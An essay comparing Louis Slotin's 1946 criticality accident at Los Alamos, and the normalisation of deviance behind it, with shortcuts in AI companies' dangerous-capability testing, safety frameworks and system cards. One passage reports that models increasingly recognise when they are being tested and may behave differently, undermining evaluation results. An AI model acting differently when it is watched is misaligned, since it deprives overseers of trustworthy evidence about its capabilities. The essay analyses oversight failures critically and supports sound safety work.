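# Louis Slotin's 1946 criticality accident, the normalisation of deviance, and shortcuts in AI safety testing

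## Tests near a danger threshold, in a nuclear laboratory and in an AI laboratory

A criticality accident is an unplanned nuclear chain reaction in a material such as uranium or plutonium. There is usually little to see, but it can give people nearby a deadly dose of radiation in less than a second. The best-known one happened on 21 May 1946 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The physicist Louis Slotin was doing an experiment by hand when he let a neutron reflector close on a plutonium core, and he died nine days later.

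Slotin had done the same experiment many times, and writers often present his death as a warning about skilled people whose shortcuts keep working. A shortcut here is any departure from the expected procedure that saves time or effort, whether or not a written rule forbade it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named the group version of this pattern normalisation of deviance. People come to accept a warning sign or a departure from procedure as normal because nothing bad has followed.

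AI companies now run a different kind of dangerous test. Before releasing a model, they try to find out whether it could, for instance, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In several public cases, a company has skipped, shortened or reinterpreted its own tests and reviews. The people who run these tests can learn from Slotin's death in 1946, partly because he was working close to a threshold that physicists could define exactly and measure.

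### Neutrons and the margin

When a neutron strikes a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and about three new neutrons. This is called fission. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, leak out through the surface, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. If k is below 1, every chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the material is critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

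A bigger lump has a higher k because a neutron inside it has farther to travel before it escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1, and it varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. A reflector is material around the core that sends escaping neutrons back into it (the Los Alamos scientists called it a tamper). A core that is subcritical on a bench can therefore become critical with no plutonium added if someone moves a metal reflector closer to it.

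Experimenters follow the approach to critical with a neutron counter. Plutonium always gives off a few stray neutrons, and each one starts a short chain. If each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation, one stray neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … neutrons, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.9 the core multiplies its stray neutrons tenfold, at 0.99 a hundredfold and at 0.999 a thousandfold. After each small adjustment the reading climbs and then levels off, which takes longer the nearer the core is to critical. Experimenters who wait for it to level off can plot 1 divided by the reading after each step and extend the line to zero, where the core would be critical.

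The climb is slow because a small minority of the neutrons are delayed. Nearly all neutrons fly out at the moment of fission, but in plutonium about 0.2 per cent come from the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind, a fraction of a second to about a minute later. When k is exactly 1, the immediate neutrons alone would give a k of only 0.998, so each burst of immediate fissions dies out and the next one starts only when delayed neutrons arrive. A plutonium core slightly above critical may therefore take more than a minute to double its power, which leaves plenty of time to back away.

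When k reaches about 1.002, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, a state that physicists call prompt critical. Delayed neutrons then no longer slow the reaction, and in bare plutonium metal one generation takes less than ten billionths of a second.

Physicists measure reactivity, which expresses how far k is from 1 (strictly, it is (k − 1)/k), in dollars. Stratton (1967), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, defines a dollar as the step in reactivity from critical to prompt critical, and a cent as a hundredth of that. For plutonium, a dollar is about 0.002 in k. At ten cents above critical, the power of a plutonium core doubles in a little over a minute, but at ten cents above prompt critical, it grows about 2.7 times in less than fifty millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react. Such an excursion, a sudden burst of fission, usually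 stops because the metal heats and expands, which lets more neutrons leak out, but by then the people at the bench have already received their dose.

A very small movement can sometimes add a dollar of reactivity, the difference between critical and prompt critical. At Oak Ridge in 1956, experimenters were adding uranium solution to a wide, shallow tank by remote control. Stratton puts the difference between critical and prompt critical in that tank at one millimetre of depth. The operators saw the power rising too fast and dropped a safety sheet into the tank to stop the reaction. The sheet was slightly bent at the bottom, and it probably raised a wave that made the liquid deep enough to pass prompt critical. At Los Alamos in 1958, a layer of plutonium-rich liquid eight inches thick was about five dollars below critical. That is a wide margin in reactivity, but the layer needed to be only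 a quarter of an inch thicker to go critical, and it did so when someone switched on a stirrer.

Going past prompt critical does not always hurt anyone. In December 1949 an operator at Los Alamos was testing two new control rods in a small reactor that held uranium solution. The operator lifted one rod at a time several times, which was safe because the other rod held the reaction down, and then lifted both together. The reactor went about 3 cents over prompt critical, and nobody noticed at once because the only instrument switched on was a thermometer. Neutrons take far longer to cause the next fission in a water solution than in metal, so the power took 0.16 seconds to grow 2.7 times. In bare plutonium, the same 3 cents would have made the power grow at least a thousand times faster. The operator received a small dose, and the reactor was undamaged.

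Stratton counted 34 such excursions up to the end of 1966, six of which killed a total of eight people. Stratton left out near misses, in which someone narrowly avoided an excursion. This matters for any argument about shortcuts, because a list of accidents does not show how often the same handling ended without an excursion.

### How an AI company tests a model for danger

Testers of AI models have a collection of trials instead of a counter of this kind, and somebody has to judge what the results mean as a whole.

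In red-teaming, the loosest kind of test, people try to make a system fail or do harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model could give serious help with something highly harmful, or carry it out alone. In both, a model can do badly for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as poor instructions, too little time, or safety training that makes it refuse. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Like a radiation counter that reads low, a test with weak elicitation makes the danger threshold look farther off than it is.

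One way to improve elicitation is to test a version of the model without its protections. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group did this for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its testers examined several versions of one model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. They got access on 26 October 2026, sent their first findings four days later and received updated launch candidates on 6 November. They sent OpenAI their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. An early version with its outer filters switched off seldom refused one class of dangerous request, and in response to the early findings OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. But the process took only 22 days from first access to public release.

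Unlike plutonium cores, models have also begun to recognise when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results are harder to trust, even when the testers are careful.

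A company's safety framework is the set of published rules it uses to turn test results into decisions. It sets out which tests the company runs, which levels of ability, called capability thresholds, call for stronger safeguards, and what must happen when a model reaches one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four thresholds in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that already exist in some form. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth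 covers models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, especially in AI.

Reaching a threshold does not generally mean stopping. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter as written. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a company that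 paused while others went ahead could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. That argument is serious, but the separation means that a reader must check whether a statement is a plan or a recommendation before calling it a promise.

Companies publish the results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes how it was tested and what the tests found. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, the company's internal use of the models, capabilities in each category of risk and safeguards. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are two forms of one model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the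 model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed its decision.

Anthropic's broadest safety document is the Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all its models in public use and some internal ones. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are normally told afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must also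 arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Trust asks for one. A full outside review with published findings is required when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that an independent researcher would need.

### Five questions for each case

Slotin's accident has little in common on the surface with a hurried software release, and a loose comparison could make almost any lapse look like his. Five questions help distinguish the lapses that resemble his from those that don't.

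A practice can be deadly even if no written rule forbids it, and a company can rewrite a rule it finds awkward or mistaken. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the August Risk Report lists updates to two of the thresholds. Such changes may well be improvements, but anyone who accuses a company of breaking its rules has to specify which version was in force at the time.

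It matters who departed from the procedure and who knew, because a bad habit that a worker hides is a different problem from one shown off to a room of colleagues. In a company, the person who departs from the procedure may also have the authority to interpret it. Anthropic's scaling officer is responsible for judgement calls on what the policy means. The company also lets staff report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a member of the board.

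When a departure from procedure has gone well before, people usually take more comfort from that record than the arithmetic justifies. If a procedure had a one in five chance of disaster each time, twelve attempts in a row would still all succeed about 7 per cent of the time. Twelve successes therefore cannot rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly accept, and they are even weaker evidence of safety if the later attempts went closer to the danger threshold than the earlier ones.

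A plutonium core's distance from criticality can be measured in cents, a unit of reactivity. Judging how close an AI model is to a danger threshold requires an argument, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. One test for research automation is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings what two would have brought before. If capabilities-relevant resources would ordinarily grow ninefold in a year, they would grow eighty-one-fold at the doubled rate. Days before the November system card, the outside evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thought the company should have declared the threshold met. METR's estimate does not settle the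 question, because Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling progress, and the first need not produce the second. Still, two informed parties disagreed about whether the same model had crossed the threshold, which could hardly happen with a plutonium core and a working counter.

At Los Alamos, the risk to experimenters came to depend on their distance from the core. In the foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the later edition of Stratton's review, the veteran experimenter Hugh Paxton recalls a person at the controls crying out "a disaster!" during an accidental burst. The operators were a quarter of a mile away, and nobody was harmed. At a bench, the person who takes the shortcut stands closest to the core. By contrast, the thresholds in AI frameworks mostly describe catastrophes that would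 harm the public, who have no say in how long a company tests.

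## The accident at Los Alamos on 21 May 1946

Louis Slotin was 35, came from Winnipeg, and had led the critical assemblies group at Los Alamos since late 1945. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he put together the core of the first atomic bomb, which was tested in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. By spring 1946 he wanted to return to research in Chicago. *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016) quotes a letter from that March in which he complained about having to help with the navy's bomb tests at Bikini Atoll and wrote that he was one of the few "experienced bomb putter-togetherers" left.

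Zeilig also interviewed K. Z. Morgan, who had worked with Slotin at Oak Ridge during the war. Morgan remembered Slotin asking colleagues one Friday to shut down a reactor so that he could adjust an experiment at the bottom of its water tank. They told him to wait for the weekend. By Monday he had stripped to his shorts, dived in and made the adjustments. Morgan told this story nearly fifty years later, so it may be exaggerated.

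### Harry Daghlian's accident with the same core

The core was a 6.2 kg ball of plutonium in two halves, with a thin coat of nickel. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) explains that Los Alamos shaped it in a hurry after the bombing of Nagasaki, for another attack on Japan. The war ended before the core was used, and the laboratory kept it for experiments.

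On the night of 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist and a friend of Slotin's, was building a reflector round this core by hand from 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks. The only other person there was an army guard, who sat 12 feet away with his back to the bench, reading a newspaper. According to Stratton, Daghlian was moving the last brick over the stack when he noticed from the neutron counters that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. The reaction went past prompt critical. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart, but by then there had been about 10<sup>16</sup> fissions. The guard saw the flash light up his newspaper.

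Daghlian died on 15 September, 25 days later. (Two official summaries give 24 and 28 days, which suggests that such documents can be unreliable on details.) He had heeded his counters and was backing away when the accident happened. It happened because he was holding a heavy piece of reflector above the core, where dropping it could only bring the core closer to critical.

On 2 October 1945 Slotin and two colleagues repeated the assembly to work out Daghlian's dose. They took it about 60 cents above critical, short of prompt critical, and the radiation built up over several seconds. The assembly produced about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> fissions, twice as many as the burst that would kill Slotin.

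Hayes's *A Summary of Accidents and Incidents Involving Radiation in Atomic Energy Activities* (US Atomic Energy Commission, 1956) records that a committee drew up seven safety rules after Daghlian's accident. The best known required at least two people to be present besides the guards, so that nobody would do this work alone again. Slotin's demonstration easily met that rule, whether or not it met the other six.

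Daghlian's was the third criticality accident at Los Alamos, though the laboratory recorded it as the first. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a later account from the laboratory, describes two earlier events in 1945 that nobody called criticality accidents at the time. In February, an experiment meant to produce short bursts produced a far larger one than intended, and the uranium blocks blistered and swelled. In June, water leaked into a plastic box of uranium, and the people nearby received nonfatal radiation doses. The experimenters were using the same uranium again three days later.

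The same account defends the experimenters against the charge of sloppy work on the grounds that thousands of troops were dying each day in 1945 and nobody could yet calculate accurately when a complicated assembly would go critical. Slotin also lacked accurate calculations, but he was not under the same wartime pressure, because the war had been over for more than eight months by the time of his accident.

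### The demonstration

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote the fullest first-hand account on 28 May 1946, while Slotin was still alive. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints it in full.

Schreiber and a colleague named Perlman reached the laboratory building, in a canyon about three miles from Los Alamos, at about 1:30 p.m. They had come to check plutonium cores and initiators (the small neutron sources that start the chain reaction in a bomb) for the Bikini tests. They waited an hour because a measurement begun that morning was still going on. Somebody had accidentally left out one of the metal shells, so part of the work had to be repeated.

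At about 2:30 they began counting the radiation from their first initiator. Alvin Graves, who was to take over Slotin's work, came in and asked to see a critical assembly, because he was planning experiments for while Slotin was away. Slotin said at first that he did not have the right materials. Then he remembered that the cores for Bikini were in the building, and he offered to do one "in about two minutes", with a beryllium reflector, once the other two had finished counting.

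Schreiber replied that he would leave if Slotin was going to do it in two minutes, but would stay if it took half an hour. He explained in his report that he was joking, since everybody had confidence in Slotin's ability and judgement. But he had a point, because two minutes left little time for the neutron count to level off after each step.

The counting ended at about 3:15, and Slotin began. He stood at a low steel table near the north end of the room, with Graves behind him to his right. Kline, Cieslicki, Young and the security guard, Patrick Cleary, stood at various distances round the table. Kline and Cieslicki were minding the neutron counters and pen recorders. Schreiber and Perlman went on working at a bench about 15 feet away.

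Schreiber glanced over now and then but did not watch closely. He assumed that Slotin "had done this before and knew how far he could go safely". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin* puts the number of earlier occasions at "several", which is less precise than confident retellings suggest. Schreiber also expected a slow approach to critical and planned to turn round when the readings became interesting.

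Two or three minutes after Slotin started, a noise or a sudden movement made Schreiber look up. He saw a blue flash round the beryllium and felt a wave of heat just as Slotin flipped the top shell off. The flash was air glowing under intense radiation. It surrounded Slotin's left hand and lasted a few tenths of a second at most.

Within seconds only Slotin, Graves and Schreiber were still in the room. Cleary ran out of the east door to the locked gate and waited while the military policeman struggled to get a whistle out of his pocket. Slotin called an ambulance and sketched where everyone had been standing.

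He then suggested that Schreiber take some film badges back into the room. These badges darken when radiation strikes them, and each man should have been wearing one. According to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948), all of them were in a lead box about 100 feet away. Schreiber carried in a handful and laid them on the reflector. This was dangerous and gave the doctors very little information, because the burst of neutrons was already over. The 1948 report adds that people who have just received a heavy dose may be unable to behave rationally.

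### The screwdriver and the burst

The core sat in the lower of two thick beryllium half-shells. Slotin held the upper one with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge rested on the lower shell, and the tip of a screwdriver in his right hand propped up the opposite edge. As he worked the screwdriver out, the gap narrowed and k rose towards 1. Then the screwdriver slipped and the upper shell dropped shut.

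As in Daghlian's experiment, gravity was pulling the reflector towards the core. Schreiber wrote in a 1993 letter to Zeilig that Slotin should have fixed the upper shell in place and raised the lower half towards it, because then any slip would have opened the gap. He was sure that Slotin knew this. Los Alamos had already built equipment that worked this way. In some of the uranium experiments of 1944 and 1945, compressed air lifted the lower half of the assembly towards the upper half, and the machine shut down automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit.

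Stratton estimates that the burst produced 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> fissions, so about a millionth of a gram of plutonium split. This released roughly enough heat to bring a mug of water to the boil, and the core's nickel coating did not break.

Since nobody had worn a badge, the laboratory estimated the doses largely from the men's blood. Neutrons turn some of the body's sodium into radioactive sodium-24, and the amount shows roughly how many neutrons a person absorbed. Stratton lists Slotin's dose as 900 rep and the other seven as 185, 116, 93, 41, 26, 18 and 18 rep. One rep (roentgen equivalent physical) was the dose that leaves about 83 ergs of energy in each gram of tissue. The 2000 edition of Stratton's review uses the rem, which also allows for the extra harm that neutrons do. Its figures are about 2,100 rem for Slotin and 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem for the others. Daghlian had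 died after a dose of 510 rem.

The doses fell steeply with distance. The 1948 report places Slotin half a metre from the core, Graves one metre away, and Schreiber and Perlman four metres away.

Nobody measured how far the core went past prompt critical. Stratton inferred from the unbroken nickel that the excess was no more than 10 or 12 cents. He then worked through an example using one cent, which is sometimes mistaken for a finding. On that assumption, the burst began with a sharp spike of 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> fissions, which ended as the metal expanded. The reaction then continued at a steadier power of about 10<sup>16</sup> fissions a second until Slotin removed the shell 0.28 seconds later. In the 2000 edition, the preferred estimate is an excess of about 10 cents, with the shell removed in perhaps less than half a second.

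These figures lead to different estimates of how much Slotin's quick reaction achieved. At one cent, the spike accounts for only 6 per cent of the fissions, and the rest occurred while he was reacting. At 10 cents, Stratton's figures for the same core in Daghlian's accident imply that about 60 per cent came in the spike, before anybody could have moved. Either way, another second at the steadier power would have added about three times as many fissions as the whole burst, and Graves might have received nearly as large a dose as Slotin. Major-General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, credited Slotin with saving seven lives. That is believable for Graves, but much less so for the two men at the far bench.

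Schreiber wrote that no neutron-triggered safety device of any kind he had seen at Los Alamos could have prevented the accident. Such a device has to detect the rise in neutrons, release a catch and move a heavy piece of metal. Even one cent above prompt critical, the power of a plutonium core grows by a factor of 2.7 in less than half a millisecond. Godiva, a machine Los Alamos built in the 1950s to produce such bursts deliberately, needed 40 milliseconds to separate its parts, but its bursts were over in 0.1 milliseconds.

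A fast enough device could still have cut the second part of the burst short. If the one-cent example is right, equipment as quick as Godiva's would have reduced the fissions to about a fifth, and Slotin's dose to roughly the one Graves survived. At 10 cents, it would have reduced the fissions only to about three quarters. No such equipment was on the table, and Schreiber wrote that Slotin "was that safety device" in this case.

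### Where the accounts conflict

All the accounts agree that the upper shell fell shut, but they differ about the shims (spacers or wedges) meant to keep it open.

Schreiber wrote that Slotin had provided wedges to stop the shell from dropping and that "this safety device failed". Schreiber was in the room, but he was looking at an initiator until the noise made him turn. He mentions the wedges only in his analysis of the causes, not in his description of what he saw. In Hayes's account, which was written ten years later and names no witness, two one-inch spacers were in place for a first check that the assembly was subcritical, then removed so that the upper shell could rest on the screwdriver. Stratton does not mention wedges or spacers.

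A fourth version comes second-hand from the guard, Cleary. In Burt Sauer's narrative, which the Los Alamos Historical Society published, Cleary said that Slotin was using the screwdriver to prise the shells apart and take out the spacers. The screwdriver slipped, the lower half tilted in its cradle, and all the spacers fell out. Cleary was standing close by, but he was no expert. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes his statement of 29 May 1946, in which he admitted that he had not known what the sphere was. Wellerstein, a historian who read numerous accounts by people in the room, writes that Slotin removed the shim right before the slip, but a photograph of the laboratory's re-enactment shows a shim still in place.

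Most likely, Slotin had taken the spacers out or was doing so. An inch-thick spacer left in place would have held the shells apart, so none can have been between them at the end. Schreiber's "failed" may mean only that the wedges did not keep the shells apart. Hayes, Sauer and Wellerstein differ on the exact moment, but in all three versions the spacers were coming out as part of the procedure. If that is right, the shell slipped by accident, but there was nothing to catch it because Slotin had removed the spacers on purpose.

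The evidence is clearer that the guard, Cleary, was in the room. Malenfant's summary of the accident puts him outside, which contradicts the report Malenfant was reprinting. Schreiber placed Cleary near the table, and Cleary himself said that he saw the blue glow and felt the heat. Blood tests support their accounts, as Cleary had absorbed about twice as many neutrons as Schreiber, or more, and Schreiber was certainly in the room.

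The distances are less certain. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's figures show that Kline absorbed more neutrons than Young, although the plan of the room shows Kline farther from the core. The plan relied on interviews after the accident, and the laboratory called the positions approximate.

Schreiber contradicts himself about the time of the flash. He says he finished counting at about 3:15, before Slotin began, but puts the flash at about 3:00. The 1948 report and Zeilig both give 3:20, which fits the rest of Schreiber's account.

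### Slotin's illness and death

Slotin's friend Philip Morrison, a physicist who also worked on the dose estimates, described the illness in a letter of 3 June 1946 to Bernard Feld at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For the first few days Slotin had sore hands and one or two attacks of nausea, but his temperature and pulse were normal. On about the fourth day he began to get worse. His stomach and intestines stopped working, and from about the fifth day he had a high fever. By the sixth day his white blood cells had almost disappeared. He became delirious on the eighth day and died at 11 a.m. on 30 May.

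Slotin's parents had been with him since the third day. His father agreed to an autopsy, although it went against the family's traditions, because he felt it would be wrong to stop Slotin, a scientist all his life, from adding to knowledge. Morrison called the death "a pure and simple case of death from radiation", but wrote that the laboratory was still "not quite sure what stopped the reaction". By then Graves's blood count was nearly back to normal.

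Morrison sent Feld a shorter and more bitter note the next day. He wrote that the hospital had mistakenly put Slotin in Daghlian's old room, and that the two men had died in the same bed. He described the accident as a "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" that had ended with "the usual slip of the hands".

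## Whether Slotin's method broke a rule, and what Los Alamos changed

Morrison's word "usual" describes a habit of the laboratory, but popular accounts more often attribute the habit to Slotin himself. *May 21, 1946* (2014), a short history in the American Physical Society's APS News, calls him "a bit of a daredevil" who preferred to remove the shims and hold the shells apart with a screwdriver, in defiance of safety protocols. Other retellings call the method his own unapproved protocol. Both descriptions imply that somebody at Los Alamos had approved a different method, but the documents of 1945 and 1946 contain little evidence of this.

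### The rules in force in May 1946

Schreiber is again the best witness. In his 1946 report to Darol Froman, the head of Slotin's division, he wrote that "the existing rules were nominally complied with" (reprinted in Malenfant). "Nominally" is a grudging word, and he used the point to argue that a new set of rules would not prevent more accidents.

Schreiber also cleared Slotin of criminal negligence. The counters were running, Slotin had provided wedges to stop the shell from dropping, and enough observers were present, whose silence Schreiber counted as agreement. In the scanned text that circulates online, a stray "Q" replaces what must have been the word "not", so the sentence about negligence could be misread as an accusation, but the reasons that follow it all favour Slotin.

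Forty-seven years later, Schreiber seemed to say the opposite. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Raemer Schreiber's Interview (1993)*, he called both Daghlian's accident and Slotin's stupid, "because there were rules which were clearly violated". He named no rule, and went straight on to say that when somebody gets killed, "you had to go around and say he was stupid", which sounds at least partly like a comment on how people talk after an accident. He also misremembered details, placing himself thirty feet from the core, twice the distance in his 1946 report, and thinking Daghlian's tungsten carbide bricks were uranium. What he wrote a week after Slotin's accident is better evidence of whether anyone broke a rule.

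The two statements may not conflict as much as they seem to. In his 1993 letter to Zeilig, Schreiber faulted Slotin for lowering the upper shell instead of raising the lower one, and added that Slotin "apparently thought he could get by with the simpler assembly". Arranging the parts so that a slip opens the gap is a principle of good practice, and Slotin plainly ignored it. Someone recalling that principle half a century later could easily call it a rule.

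Hayes, Malenfant and Zeilig cite no rule that required spacers throughout the experiment or forbade the screwdriver. Hayes counts seven rules after Daghlian's accident, of which Malenfant mentions only the one against working alone. Zeilig writes that the laboratory also developed two spacers to keep the beryllium shells from closing completely, but does not say that anyone ordered experimenters to leave them in. In Hayes's account, taking the spacers out was a step in the procedure.

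Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official history written in 1946 and 1947, record one much broader order, in which the laboratory's director told staff to stop any practice known to be unsafe, whatever its priority. They give no date for the order, but describe it as part of an increased emphasis on safety that failed to prevent the accidents. If it was in force on 21 May, it arguably covered Slotin's method. But it depended on somebody recognising that a practice was unsafe, and Slotin, who led the group, was best placed to do that.

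Slotin may even have been the reason there were no better safeguards. Robert Brode, a Berkeley physicist who had worked on the engineering side of the bomb, wrote in a September 1946 letter, quoted by Zeilig, that the affair was by all accounts a scandal. Brode had gathered that Slotin was negligent, and that automatic safeguards were missing largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. Brode admitted that physicists like him could not easily get the exact details, so this is gossip, though early and from within the profession. If it is true, "unapproved" is an odd word for the method, because Slotin's approval was the one that mattered.

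Few people could have overruled Slotin. Truslow and Smith report that the post of Laboratory Safety Engineer lapsed in January 1946 and stayed empty until December, while some of the divisions' own safety organisations lost interest and fell apart. These posts may have dealt mainly with ordinary industrial hazards, so it is far from certain that a safety engineer would have looked at a critical assembly. Robert Bacher, whose group Slotin had joined in 1944, also left that January. The director expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size, and about an eighth of those who remained were working on the Bikini tests.

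Malenfant's own verdict is much harsher than Schreiber's. He concludes that management was negligent because it failed to see the need for effective safety controls and suitable procedures. He also condemns the spur-of-the-moment experiment, the cluttered room and the lack of any plan or record. Malenfant was presenting the accident to a safety workshop in 1996, in the format of a modern incident bulletin. He writes as if Slotin were still in hospital, so a reader could easily mistake his verdict for the finding of an official inquiry in 1946. His criticisms are reasonable, but he judges by the standards of fifty years later, so they are poor evidence of what Los Alamos had asked of Slotin.

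Slotin's method was a shortcut because it saved him the trouble of using a safer arrangement he knew about. The claim that it was unapproved depends on a rule that none of these accounts quotes.

### Fermi's warning and the silence in the room

Almost every retelling includes a warning from Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first nuclear reactor. In Zeilig's version, Fermi told Slotin after Daghlian's death that he would not last a year if he kept "doing that experiment". In The New Yorker's version, Fermi said Slotin would be "dead within a year" if he continued. APS News uses the same phrase, but there Fermi's warning was about what would happen if Slotin kept flouting the safety protocols.

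None of the three gives a source, and the earliest, Zeilig's, appeared in 1995, four decades after Fermi's death. The timing is possible, because Truslow and Smith list Fermi as leaving Los Alamos on 31 December 1945, about three and a half months after Daghlian died. Still, people are especially likely to repeat and sharpen a prediction that came true.

In Zeilig's version Fermi objects to the experiment itself, however carefully anyone did it, while in the APS version he objects to breaking a protocol. If Zeilig is right, the warning counts against the laboratory, which let the hand experiments go on, at least as much as against Slotin.

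A less famous complaint is better sourced, because the account comes from the man who made it. Robert Wilson, who led one of the wartime physics divisions, recalled helping a member of the critical assemblies group stack cubes of enriched uranium hydride on a wooden table, with a single neutron counter to warn them. Wilson noticed that the counter was not responding because its voltage supply had burnt out. Once repaired, it lit up immediately. He said a few more cubes would have taken the stack past critical. He raged about it to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day for the first bomb test and let the matter drop. Wilson said that if he had persisted, "I might have saved the lives of two people".

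Nobody complained on the afternoon of 21 May. Schreiber thought that everyone present except Perlman and the guard should share the responsibility equally, himself included, because they knew enough about critical assemblies to have protested. This was generous to Slotin, but it implies that the others knew more about what he was doing than they did. Schreiber was busy at another bench. Graves was there to learn how the work was done, and Kline, a 26-year-old graduate, had come over to observe. Schreiber wrote in his 1993 letter that several colleagues knew about Slotin's demonstrations but were unaware of the unsafe method until too late: "After all, he was the expert in this work." Most of the people in the room trusted Slotin, but they could not have approved a method they had not noticed.

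### What a record of success could show

That trust rested partly on his record. Retellings often say he had done the experiment almost a dozen times, but Schreiber gave no number in his 1946 report, his 1993 interview, or the letter as Zeilig quotes it. A generous assumption is that Slotin had done twelve earlier runs without an accident.

If each run has the same chance p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A common upper limit on p is the value that would give such a clean record only a 5 per cent chance. For twelve runs, (1 − p)<sup>12</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 22 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, twelve successes therefore cannot rule out a method that goes wrong more than one time in five. If "several" earlier runs meant five, the limit is 45 per cent. Slotin would have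 needed 299 clean runs to bring it down to 1 per cent.

Laplace's rule of succession is one way to make a best guess at the chance of failure, rather than set an upper limit. It treats every value of p as equally likely at the outset and, after n runs without a failure, puts the chance of failure on the next run at 1/(n + 2). After twelve successes that is one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent. An experimenter who knew the equipment could reasonably begin with a lower figure, but the grounds for it would have to come from the equipment, and with this equipment one slip would obviously close the gap.

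Even a small risk adds up over repeated runs. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in fifty runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. Until an accident happens, every run seems to confirm that the method works. Near misses can also make the method look safer than it is, because they are recorded as successes, as Wilson's afternoon with the dead counter would have been.

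These sums hold only if the runs were alike, and the last one was probably different because Slotin improvised it. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein suggested that the irregularity, the audience and a tighter schedule than normal may each have made an error more likely, though he called this speculation. In 1946, Schreiber also criticised Slotin for going too fast and paying too little attention to the details of the method. If Slotin had usually worked more slowly, his earlier runs were safer, and their success is little evidence of how risky this one was.

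If haste was normal, as Morrison's phrase "usual hasty" experiment suggests, the runs were more alike than Wellerstein supposes, and Slotin had simply been lucky for a while. None of these accounts includes a surviving record of the earlier runs, so we can't choose between the two explanations with much confidence.

Schreiber also wrote that there should have been a "dry run" without the plutonium, to check the mechanical operations. Slotin could have lowered the shell over a dummy core several hundred times in a few afternoons, without danger, and counted how often the screwdriver moved when he did not want it to. He would have learned more about the weakest part of the method this way than from as many demonstrations as he could safely have given with the real core.

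### Schreiber's recommendations

The accident ended this kind of work by hand. Truslow and Smith say the two deaths halted all critical assembly experiments and led to an elaborate system of remote control. In their view, the second death proved that such accidents could happen "with the most senior personnel in charge".

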